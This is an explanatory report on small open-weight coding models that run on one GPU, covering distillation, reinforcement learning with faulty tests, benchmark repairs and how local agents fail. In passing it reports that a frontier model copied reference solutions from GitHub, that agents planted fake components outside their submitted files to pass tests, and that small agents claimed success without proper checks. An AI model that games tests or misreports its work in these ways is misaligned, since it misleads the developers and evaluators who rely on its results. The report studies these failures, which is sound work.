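The training program then changes the weights slightly, so that the tokens of the two passing attempts become more likely and those of the six failing attempts less likely. If the passing attempts reproduced the bug before editing and the failing ones did not, the model will reproduce bugs a little more often, including on other issues. The standard form of GRPO, which Han and colleagues use, also divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation of the rewards. Here the standard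 deviation is 0.43, which gives +1.73 for each passing attempt and −0.58 for each failing one.

| Attempts that pass | Mean reward | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

When all attempts at a task pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. In Zhang and colleagues' runs on ordinary training tasks, this happened in 38% of the groups of eight attempts. A model that solves hardly any tasks cannot learn much by this method, so developers usually train it on recorded sessions first.

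Test results are also a crude signal, because every step of a passing attempt gets the same credit, even if half the commands were pointless. Han and colleagues, at the Chinese phone maker vivo, added a second model that scores each attempt against a list of criteria for the issue, such as whether the agent edited the right files. Any pass still earns more than any failure, but the score also ranks passes against other passes and failures against other failures. The model being trained can then learn something even from eight failures, because some came closer than others.

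Their results show the effect of each stage of training. Training on sessions from Claude and the open-weight model MiniMax 2.5, with unnecessary steps removed, brought a 4B model to 37.8% and the 30B-A3B model to 59.2%. Reinforcement learning with tests alone then lowered the smaller model to 36.2% and raised the larger one to 61.1%. With the added criteria, the smaller model reached 38.9% and the larger one 63.5%. Fu and colleagues list the original 30B-A3B model at 22.0% with another scaffold, so the recorded sessions account for most of its gain. The larger model reached 71.2% when the scoring model also chose among several possible commands at each step, but the average time per issue rose from 22 minutes to 37.

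The four projects used different scaffolds and context limits, so gaps of a few points between them mean little.

| Model | Starting model | Training | Reported cost | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA-32B | Qwen3-32B | 25,000 unchecked sessions | about $9,000 (estimate) | 49.5–54.2% |
| CoderForge 32B | Qwen3-32B | 155,000 sessions that passed tests | $130,000 for the data | 59.4% |
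| OpenSWE-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 13,000 selected sessions | $1.47 million, mostly for tasks | 62.4% |
| SWE-TRACE 4B | Qwen3-4B | sessions, then reinforcement learning | not given | 38.9% |
| SWE-TRACE 30B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | sessions, then reinforcement learning | not given | 63.5% |

Faulty tests can cause reinforcement learning to reward the wrong behavior. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to examine 2,001 tasks from SWE-Gym, a public training collection. They counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an actual patch that did what the issue asked, and 55% of the tasks had such a test. One issue asks for a warning without specifying its wording, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four others failed only because their wording differed.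 GRPO then rewarded the model for guessing the sentence.

Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves. In the study's sample of original tasks, 74% of these never-solved tasks had a faulty test, compared with 20% of the tasks that the model sometimes solved. But dropping them prevents little harm, because tasks the model always fails have almost no effect on its weights, and the harm comes from the faulty tasks that it sometimes solves.

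To measure the effect of checking the tasks, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 512 original tasks and, separately, on 512 checked tasks of matching difficulty, with three runs for each set. The models trained on checked tasks scored 62.6% on the SWE-bench Verified subset and 56.2% on SWE-bench Pro, which includes other programming languages. Those trained on the original tasks scored 60.2% and 53.5%, and the SWE-bench Pro score was no better than the 53.8% the model had scored before this training. Scores from the two sets of runs overlap on each benchmark, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Each run took 168 to 401 GPU-hours, or roughly $340 to $800 at the $2 an hour that Shen and colleagues assume for a different GPU.

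### How much comes from closed models?

Distillation is a standard technique, and large developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes contentious when a company trains on the outputs of a competitor's closed model, often against the competitor's terms of service.

Some cases of training on another model's output are publicly documented. Han and colleagues name Claude as a teacher, and Shen and colleagues list several earlier agents trained on its output. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, and company and government documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. It found companies and universities using American models to make training data for Qwen and other Chinese systems. American companies also use Chinese models this way. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated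 distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for Inkling.

The claims about secret, large-scale copying come from the American developers and their government. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation in September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Two of the six, Alibaba and Z.ai, make single-GPU models, and the agencies allege that Alibaba used distillation to improve the Qwen family.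 China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*.

If the figures are right, the copying was large enough to improve a model substantially. CoderForge raised a 32B model's score by about 36 points using 15.6 million calls to its teacher model, about as many as the exchanges Anthropic counted across three companies.

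Distillation from closed models is still unlikely to fully explain the short lag, which Epoch AI put at about four months for the best open-weight models in May 2026. In August 2025 it had found that models for consumer GPUs matched frontier performance within a year or less. SERA, CoderForge and OpenSWE got their results using only open-weight teachers, but those teachers came from Alibaba and Z.ai and may have passed on skills that originated in closed models. Closed models can also be less useful as teachers because their developers often hide the full reasoning. When Shen and colleagues trained models on nearly the same number of sessions from each teacher, they got 38.5% with the open-weight GLM-4.5-Air and 30.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two teachers score about the same. The US agencies allege that Chinese companies extract hidden reasoning, which would remove part of this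 disadvantage.

A student also needs a capable base model, and pretraining one takes a great deal of computing power. Distillation from closed models probably shortens the lag in reasoning and agent work, but the size of the effect is unknown. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without the closed model's outputs, which none of these experiments did.

### What it costs an outsider to add a skill

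Shen and colleagues specialised Qwen3-32B to a single project for about $1,300 by training it on 8,000 sessions generated from that project's code. The version for Django, a web framework, solved 52.2% of the Django tasks, compared with 51.2% for its teacher, which has 110 billion weights, and 45.6% for a student trained on 10,000 general sessions. The version for the mathematics library SymPy also slightly outscored the teacher, but the one for the documentation tool Sphinx scored 37.1%, below the teacher's 43.5%. The leads over the teacher are small enough to be due to chance, and they disappeared when both models had a longer context. All three projects are public, so the method remains untested on private code.

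These prices cover only the final run. Dettmers began working on coding agents in August 2024, and the SERA team had 32 GPUs, later 96, and tried two other approaches first. Others can now skip most of that work because Ai2 has published 200,000 sessions, Together AI its whole dataset, and the OpenSWE team all its tasks. Anyone who uses ready-made sessions pays only for the training, which Shen and colleagues put at 5.6 cents a session, or about $450 for 8,000.

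A hospital or a bank could fine-tune a model to work with its internal software without sending any code to an AI company. Fine-tuning can also teach a model harmful skills or remove its refusals. A criminal group, for example, could train a model on recordings of successful computer break-ins.

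## How far behind the frontier are they on coding tests?

When Qwen3.8-27B came out in August 2026, it scored 16 to 31 percentage points below the best closed model on three tests of coding agents. The single-GPU models of 2026 were roughly five months to a year behind the frontier. The gap varies with the test, and one widely used test had so many faulty tasks that its maintainers rebuilt it.

### What the tests require

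SWE-bench Verified has 500 repair tasks, all from Python projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 software developers screened the tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests, with three developers checking each task. SWE-Bench Pro, its intended successor, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, and JavaScript or TypeScript. Each task has a written specification, and a correct solution often changes several files.

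In Terminal-Bench 2.1, the agent completes jobs from the command line, and some, such as setting up a server, don't involve repairing code. DeepSWE 1.1 contains the long programming tasks that Kim used to compare compressed models. In all four tests, a program checks the result, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

### Scores on the same versions

The scores below come from Qwen's model cards for its 27B model and for Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion weights. The SWE-Bench Pro scores are from the original version of that test.

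| Model | Class | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro V1 | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | single-GPU | 73.0 | 61.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | single-GPU | 63.4 | 53.5 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | open-weight, needs a server | 86.6 | 67.7 | 56.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 78.2 | 53.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 84.6 | 69.2 | 59.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 84.6 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
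| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 88.8 | 64.6 | 73.0 |

Qwen3.8-27B trails the best closed-model score by 15.8 points on Terminal-Bench, 18.3 on SWE-Bench Pro and 30.8 on DeepSWE. On NL2Repo-Bench, a test of writing a whole project, it scores 42.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 69.4.

Long tasks probably widen the gap because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. GPT-5.6 Sol completes 73% of DeepSWE tasks, and Qwen3.8-27B completes 42%. If every task took 150 steps, about the DeepSWE average, and every step had to succeed, failure rates of 0.21% and 0.57% per step would produce those scores. Real agents can correct many of their mistakes, so the example only illustrates the effect. Qwen3.8-27B fails about twice as many tasks as the leader on each of the three tests, so the gap varies less between the tests when measured by failures.

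The leader also changes from test to test. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest scores on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, but on SWE-Bench Pro it is only 2.9 points ahead of Qwen3.8-27B and far behind Claude Fable 5. Someone could cite only that 2.9-point gap to argue that a model running on a gaming card can match the frontier.

Qwen3.8-Max has 89 times as many weights as the 27B model and scores 6 to 14 points higher. It beats all three Claude models on Terminal-Bench but trails Claude Fable 5 by 12 to 13 points on the other two tests. An open-weight model that needs a server may therefore have nearly caught up on Terminal-Bench while one that fits on a gaming card is still well behind.

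Much of this gap doesn't show up on SWE-bench Verified. Alibaba Cloud reports 77.2% for Qwen3.6-27B, slightly more than the 76.2% of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model almost 15 times its size. But the 27B model solved only 13.3% of the tasks in DeepSWE. Its successor, released less than four months later according to Qwen's listed dates, more than tripled that score with the same number of weights.

The figures for Qwen3.8-27B come from its developer, although Kim's comparison, in which the 16-bit original solved 44 of 113 tasks (38.9%), supports the DeepSWE result. The developer's figures presumably describe the original weights, which do not fit on a gaming card. If a 4-bit version solves about 90% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original, as Unsloth's did, its score would be about 38%, based on the developer's figure.

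The closed models in the table led in August, and stronger ones have been released since, so the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and the leaders of December is probably larger than the one in the table. Developers of closed models increasingly report other tests. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi lists nine tests in the graphs that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra, and none of the three in the table is among them.

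### How long ago was the frontier at the same level?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs a server, became public on 4 November 2026. It scored 337 points on the Progress Index, the testing company Artificial Analysis's scale for comparing models over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model appeared in the following weeks, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

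Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* found an average lag of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. For each day in that period, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. Averaging over days raises the figure because it includes the waits between releases, while ignoring differences too small to be significant lowers it.

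Other estimates for 2026 are similar. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate for open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the main index from Artificial Analysis and puts the gap at 3.4 months in June, down from a peak of almost ten around December 2024.

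A model can be many points behind but only a short time behind if the frontier is moving fast. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on Artificial Analysis's main index and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had just changed the tests in that index, so Raschka's constant scale is the better guide to how the lag has changed. The Tom's Hardware article warns that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months. According to the article, they fall short especially in areas such as cybersecurity, and Epoch AI puts the large open-weight model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

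All these estimates describe the best open-weight models of any size, most of which are far too large for a gaming card. For single-GPU models, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months in August 2025, taking an RTX 5090 as the hardware limit. For example, the July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, six months after OpenAI's o3-mini scored 55. Epoch used science and knowledge questions, users' votes and this general index, so the estimate is weak evidence of how far coding agents lag.

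The same reasoning gives rough figures for 2026. Epoch AI lists ECI scores for the hosted versions of two 35B-A3B models from Alibaba. Artificial Analysis gives Qwen3.8-27B 52 points on its main index, and yaroslavvb found that GPT-5.4 was the first closed model to reach 51. The Terminal-Bench scores in the table above allow a third comparison.

| Single-GPU model | Weights released | Measure | Closed model used for comparison | Lag at release |
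|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | February 2026 | ECI | o3 (April 2025), higher score | at least 10 months |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | ECI | o3 (April 2025), higher score | at least 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026), first to reach 51 | at most 5 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), higher score | at least 6 months |

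Where the closed model scored higher than the open one, the lag is a minimum, because an earlier closed model may have matched the open model's score. The five-month lag is a maximum, because no closed model had reached even 51 points before GPT-5.4. This figure also depends on versions 4.1 and 4.1.1 of the index being comparable.

The ECI comparisons are uncertain. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks* identifies Qwen3.6 Flash as the hosted version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Qwen3.6 Flash scored 145.2, with an interval of 142.5 to 152.1, and o3 scored 147.3, with an overlapping interval of 144.2 to 154.3. Epoch's rule of ignoring insignificant differences would give a shorter lag.

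The 2026 figures are close to Epoch's range from 2025, with one good result below it. The difference between spring and August comes partly from a better model and partly from a different scale. Qwen3.8-27B's lag has also grown since its release. By 3 December, GPT-5.4 was nine months old, so the single-GPU lag on that index could have reached nine months unless a newer small model had scored higher. The corresponding lag for large open-weight models was three months on Raschka's scale.

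Mozilla's report is less favourable. The best open model for one GPU scored 40 on the Artificial Analysis index, 23 points below the top score, and the best one for a single server scored 52.6. Mozilla's data ran to 1 September, but its chart presumably left out Qwen3.8-27B, which had come out two weeks earlier and scored 52. That model generated 160 million tokens during the tests, compared with a median of 43 million for comparable models. One graphics card generating 100 tokens per second would need 18 days to produce that many.

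### How SWE-Bench Pro changed 480 of its 731 tasks

A coding test is fair only if it accepts every solution that follows the instruction and rejects all others. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks by this standard in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and repaired or removed 480 (66%).

They first repaired 40 of the containers in which the agents work, some of which included leaked test files. An automated audit then flagged 387 tasks, which engineers revised. In the next round, an AI agent compared each task's instruction with the hidden tests and the reference solution. Four combinations of model and scaffold also attempted every task, and another model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure. These two checks flagged 200 tasks.

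Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours examining the flags. When one of them changed an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference solution wrote a program from the new text alone. They kept the change only if that program passed the hidden tests. After a final review of the whole set, 642 tasks remained, 391 of which had task-specific repairs.

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
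|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading program or container | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instruction leaves out | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the required change | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

In one task, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instruction said to use the folder name if an application's name was unreadable, so two agents reported "Sample.app". The hidden test expected "Sample", because the reference solution removes the ".app" ending. The new instruction mentions this. Another task had tests that were too lenient. It required a new cache, but the tests covered only error cases, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed. The engineers had decided not to write new tests, so they removed the task.

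The 66% figure does not mean that two-thirds of the old grades were wrong. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the engineers changed only files that control the grading, often to run only the relevant tests instead of all of a project's tests. Another 15 repairs fixed no defect. In an audit that Dan and colleagues cite, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Leaked solutions, by contrast, inflated scores. The projects are public, so an agent with internet access can look up the actual repair. One frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it solved only 237 of them once the researchers blocked GitHub. V2 therefore cuts off all network access except the connection to the model. Some agents then made a fake version of a software component they could not download and placed it outside the files they submitted. V2 catches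 this by testing the agent's patch on a fresh copy of the project.

Scores on V1 and V2 are not comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 64.6% on V1 in Qwen's table and 95.5% on V2, with slightly different settings. The 38-point difference between Claude Opus 5's 99.4% on V2 and Qwen3.8-27B's 61.7% on V1 therefore doesn't measure the gap between the two models. Dan and colleagues tested no single-GPU model. The lowest-scoring open-weight model in their main comparison was Inkling, which needs a server and scored 89.9%. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 56.9% and Claude Opus 5 solved 98.0%, so a small model might also fall much further behind on these tasks than on the full set.

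The rebuilt test also gives reason to doubt the narrow gaps in the V1 column. Tasks that reject correct solutions lower the scores of strong models most, because weaker models would have failed many of those tasks anyway. That could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol was barely ahead of Qwen3.8-27B. Copied solutions could also have raised either model's score, but the published percentages aren't enough to work out by how much.

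### Scaffolds, memory and tuning

Developers choose the scaffold for their own tests, and that choice can favour their models. To measure the effect, Dan and colleagues tested three large open-weight models on V2, each with three scaffolds.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

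The difference between a model's best and worst scaffold ranged from 0.9 to 7.5 points and was largest for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. Small models may be at least as sensitive to the choice of scaffold, given the large differences that Zhao and colleagues found among lightweight models. The scaffold also affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent, which would double the wait on a slow machine.

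Scores can also change when an organisation changes its own test setup. Epoch AI's scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly after it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch AI now labels the test "flawed" and has estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors, so a lead of one or two points on it means little.

Blocking internet access does not prevent a model from reproducing a solution from its training data. The SWE-Bench Pro projects and their repairs were public before the tested models came out. Developers can also train models specifically for the kinds of task in well-known tests. Epoch warned in 2025 that small open-weight models were more likely to be tuned this way, so their lag in practical use might be somewhat longer than the scores indicate. Qwen3.6-27B's scores of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 13.3% on DeepSWE fit that warning,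 but a real weakness on long tasks would produce the same pattern.

### One attempt or a hundred

Most published scores are pass@1, the percentage of tasks a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the percentage it solves at least once in k attempts. *mini-coder-1.7b*, a model card by ricdomolm, gives both scores for several models on SWE-bench Verified, all run with mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@100 |
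|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 33.2% | 67.4% |
| mini-coder, 4B version | 26.8% | 60.2% |
| mini-coder-1.7b | 18.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4.0% | 25.1% |

With 1.7 billion weights, mini-coder-1.7b is small enough for almost any laptop. It learned from 400,000 recorded sessions, with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B as its teacher. Repeated attempts raise its score from 18.6% to 50.4%, which is a large gain but far less than chance alone would suggest. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

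1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model had an 18.6% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would solve 56% of the tasks within four attempts and more than 99.9999% within 100 (1 − 0.814^100).

The shortfall shows that the success rate differs greatly between tasks. A task that the model solves in 5% of attempts has a 0.6% chance of remaining unsolved after 100. Nearly all of the 49.6% of tasks that it never solved must therefore have much lower success rates, many close to zero. If both scores come from the same attempts, the model succeeds on average in 18.6 ÷ 50.4, or 37%, of its attempts at the tasks it solved at least once. More attempts make up for bad luck on those tasks but help very little with the rest.

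The smaller model failed about half of the tasks on every attempt, and only some of those tasks were faulty. The teacher model solved 67.4% of the tasks within 100 attempts, so at least 17% of the tasks were solvable but the smaller model never solved them.

Pass@100 also depends on a way to recognise the successful attempt, which the benchmark's hidden tests provide. A programmer whose project has good tests could run a small model overnight and keep a patch that passes. Without such tests, the programmer would have to read up to 100 patches to find a correct one.

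## What can they get done in real programming work?

Single-GPU models can finish small, well-described programming jobs, especially when they can run the code and see whether it works. They do much worse when a request leaves out details, when a session gets long or when the surrounding software requires an exact format. Most of the evidence comes from small studies and individual programmers' reports.

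### A local model working for a closed one

A popular way to save money is to have a closed model direct the work while a free local model writes the code. Jain tested this in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), after several months of connecting open-weight models to coding agents. The closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each task, wrote instructions for the local model and decided whether to use its code. Hidden checks then tested the result. Opus also did the tasks alone, for comparison.

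The first suite had five small TypeScript tasks, each attempted three times under each condition. The second had 15 small projects that Jain created for the test, also attempted three times each, with the local models running on a 32 GB Apple laptop.

| Suite | Who wrote the code | Passed | Opus charges per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Opus alone | 15 of 15 | $0.136 |
| First | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B (3-bit), whole task at once | 12 of 15 | $0.214 |
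| First | Same model, task split up where Opus saw fit | 14 of 15 | $0.199 |
| Second | Opus alone | 45 of 45 | $0.153 |
| Second | Nemotron Cascade 2 (4-bit) | 12 of 45 | $1.313 |
| Second | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B (4-bit) | 0 of 45 | – |

Strict rules explain much of the collapse in the second suite. The local model had one attempt, two minutes and at most 4,096 tokens. It had to return its code as a single object in JSON, a structured data format, and leave the parameter lists of existing functions unchanged. Qwen3-Coder returned invalid JSON 13 times and changed a parameter list 26 times.

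Most of those changes were trivial. Programmers often mark an unused parameter with an underscore, as in "_entries", and the models dropped the underscore when they used the parameter. This usually doesn't break code that calls the function. Jain later ran the hidden checks on the 36 pieces that had failed only on this rule, 23 from Qwen3-Coder and 13 from Nemotron. Nineteen passed unchanged, 12 of them from Qwen3-Coder, and the other 17 contained real errors. The score of 0 out of 45 therefore understates how well Qwen3-Coder wrote code, but even with those 12 counted, it would have passed only 27% of the time.

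Delegation also failed to save money. Opus still had to read the project, write the instructions and inspect the answer, and these programming tasks cost only about 14 cents when Opus did them alone. The Opus charges per pass were 8.6 times as high with Nemotron as without it.

Another practical problem is the wait before the model starts to respond. In Jain's logs of everyday sessions with Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the median wait for the first token was 69.4 seconds when the software had to process a prompt of 30,000 to 36,000 tokens from the beginning, but 2.8 seconds when it could reuse at least 90% of the prompt from its cache. Coding programs also send side requests, for example to generate a title for the conversation. On a machine with room for only one cached session, such a request can replace the main session in the cache, and the programmer's next message then takes a minute instead of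 a few seconds.

These tests show that a small local model can write working code for small jobs, and that the rules around it can cause good code to be discarded. They don't establish a success rate for current models, because the local models tested are older than Qwen3.8-27B, the tasks are all in one language and easy enough for Opus to pass every time, and each task was attempted only three times. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) compared 584 runs of coding agents and found that results varied more between identical runs than between agents. The gap between 12 and 14 passes out of 15 is therefore too small to be meaningful.

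Jain also replaced 16 sessions that a subscription limit had stopped before they began. If these are counted as failures, the scores are 37 of 45 for Opus alone and 8 of 45 for Nemotron. The records are private. Jain is also developing self-hosted AI infrastructure that may become a business, though that would give Jain little reason to report poor results for delegation.

### What changes when the model can test its code

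The local models in Jain's second suite had no chance to correct their mistakes. In *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?*, Bantel, Roth and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models a compiler, sample data and up to two hours per task. Each model had to write seven numerical routines, such as matrix multiplication, first as an ordinary program and then with each of four frameworks for spreading work over many processor cores. The models ran on a server, but Qwen3.8-27B also fits on a gaming card at 4 bits.

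Qwen3.8-27B got 30 of the 35 programs right. Its fastest matrix multiplication took 0.159 seconds, compared with 0.176 for a widely used expert-written library. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, a model of similar total size, got only six right, and in 29 of its 35 sessions it never compiled anything. Across all five models, 90 of the 108 programs that an agent had compiled at least once were correct, compared with 5 of the 67 that it had never compiled. Weaker models also compiled less, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of testing, but Bantel and colleagues found that the strong models fixed most of their errors by testing.

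A program can pass a test and still be poor. Qwen3.6-35B passed the correctness check 29 times, but seven of its supposedly parallel programs did no work in parallel.

Sometimes the model has no correct answer to check its work against. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave models small enough for consumer hardware 20 tasks in preparing data from a long-running British survey. Gemma 4 31B did best, fully completing 75% of its attempts, followed by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with 73%. The weakest model to produce any valid results, Ministral 3 14B, completed 38%. Its scripts ran without warnings, but one coded missing incomes as 1 instead of −1. In a later analysis, that error turned an estimated £39 income disadvantage for people in paid work at 19 into an £11 advantage.

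### Three models with six scaffolds

*Pairing Matters*, the October 2026 scaffold comparison, gives the broadest picture of how such agents fail. Zhao and colleagues ran three models with six scaffolds on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using one H100 data-centre GPU. Two of the models, GLM-4.7-Flash and Devstral Small, would fit on a gaming card after compression, but the third, Qwen3-Coder-Next, is too large.

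| Tasks solved | OpenHands | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | Agentless | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 63 | 61 | 57 | 22 | 39 | 19 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 42 | 51 | 49 | 51 | 23 | 28 |
| Devstral Small | 54 | 44 | 22 | 31 | 17 | 27 |

Devstral Small solved more than twice as many tasks with OpenHands as with mini-SWE-agent. The makers of OpenHands helped develop the model. Two closed models from 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5, solved 68 and 70 of the same tasks with OpenHands.

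The closed models also used fewer tokens. GPT-5 used roughly 1 million per solved task and Claude 4 Sonnet 2.8 million, by the researchers' estimate, while Devstral Small used 4.3 million and GLM-4.7-Flash 5.1 million with the same scaffold. A small model is cheap per token but may need several times as many tokens to solve a task.

Of the 1,800 runs, 1,100 failed. Two Claude models sorted the failures independently and agreed on 71% of them, so the counts are approximate.

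| Kind of failure | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, stall or exhausted budget | 193 | 107 | 86 |
| Wrong or incomplete repair | 93 | 128 | 141 |
| Success claimed without proper checks | 18 | 41 | 82 |
| Edits in the wrong files | 19 | 33 | 77 |
| Breakdown between model and scaffold | 16 | 47 | 19 |
| All failed runs | 339 | 356 | 405 |

The two single-GPU models failed most often by writing an incorrect fix. Better software around the model can reduce loops and breakdowns, but it probably helps less when the model's diagnosis of the bug is wrong.

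### How the failures come about

Small models can fail at programming tasks because they write tool calls in the wrong format. Each scaffold expects its own format. To replace text in a file, for example, the scaffold OpenCode uses fields called "oldString" and "newString", while Pi uses "old_text" and "new_text" (Böckeler, 2026, *Viability of local models for coding*). A model that often met one format in training may produce it even when the prompt specifies another. Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried small models for about four weeks on laptops with 48 and 64 GB of memory. The models often got such field names wrong but could usually recover after an error message. Gemma 4 E4B, the smallest model in Nixon and colleagues' study, never recovered and failed every task because it could not keep to the scaffold's format.

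The fault can also lie in the software between the model and the scaffold. A template puts the conversation into the form the model saw in training, and a parser turns the model's output into commands. *Pushing Local Models With Focus And Polish*, an essay by a programmer who builds such tools, warns that one bad choice in this chain can make a model perform worse without a visible error. Jain's own translation program had a bug of this kind. It received the model's command in fragments and overwrote each fragment with the next instead of joining them.

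Models can get stuck in loops. After several failed attempts, the model's context consists largely of failures, which probably makes another similar one more likely. Nixon and colleagues saw agents get stuck on their first bugs when the models chose tokens with little randomness, so the researchers increased it. Böckeler noticed small models repeating themselves in their reasoning, writing one "Wait" after another. The models were faster with reasoning switched off, and did as well or slightly better.

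The scaffold also affects how models fail. Loops and exhausted budgets made up 95% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures with SWE-agent but only 32% with OpenHands. Stronger models can fail to stop, too. Qwen3.8-27B reached the two-hour limit in 17 of Bantel and colleagues' 35 sessions, often after writing a correct program, because it kept trying to make the code faster.

**Lost instructions.** Laptop users keep the context window small to save memory. Böckeler often found 32,000 tokens too few and settled on 64,000 as a minimum. When the window fills, the scaffold replaces older messages with a summary, which can leave out a rule the user gave at the start. Jain forced early summaries in 12 tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which is too large for a gaming card. In six of the tests, the scaffold summarised the work of a helper agent, and none of those helpers finished its task.

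A model can also start without its full instructions. In Jain's first suite, the software cut off roughly the last 220 characters of two prompts, and both attempts failed.

**Unstated assumptions.** Benchmark tasks usually come with a full description, but people's requests often don't. In King and Flanigan's *Dialogue-SWEBench* (2026), the agent gets only a vague opening request and has to ask a simulated user for the rest. With the OpenHands scaffold, Devstral Small 2 solved 26.8% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 47.5%. With a version of the scaffold designed for asking questions, they solved 42.2% and 54.6%. Closed models therefore also struggle with incomplete requests, and some of this weakness is easy to correct. Training may encourage the weakness, because a model that learns from recorded repairs and automatic tests has no user to ask.

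Nixon and colleagues found the same problem when they shortened their instructions. The best model got 63% of variables right, down from 86%. Much of the drop came from codes for missing answers, which the short instructions did not explain and the models handled in their own way.

### Why people run them anyway

The most common reason to run a model locally is privacy, because code and data can stay on the machine. Some researchers have no other choice, since many agreements for health and survey data forbid them to send individual records to an outside service. But the protection depends on the agent's tools, because an agent that searches the web can still send out parts of what it has read.

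Local models also keep working on a plane, behind a hospital's firewall or during a provider's outage. Meswani gives offline work, privacy and predictable cost as Microsoft's reasons for supporting local models.

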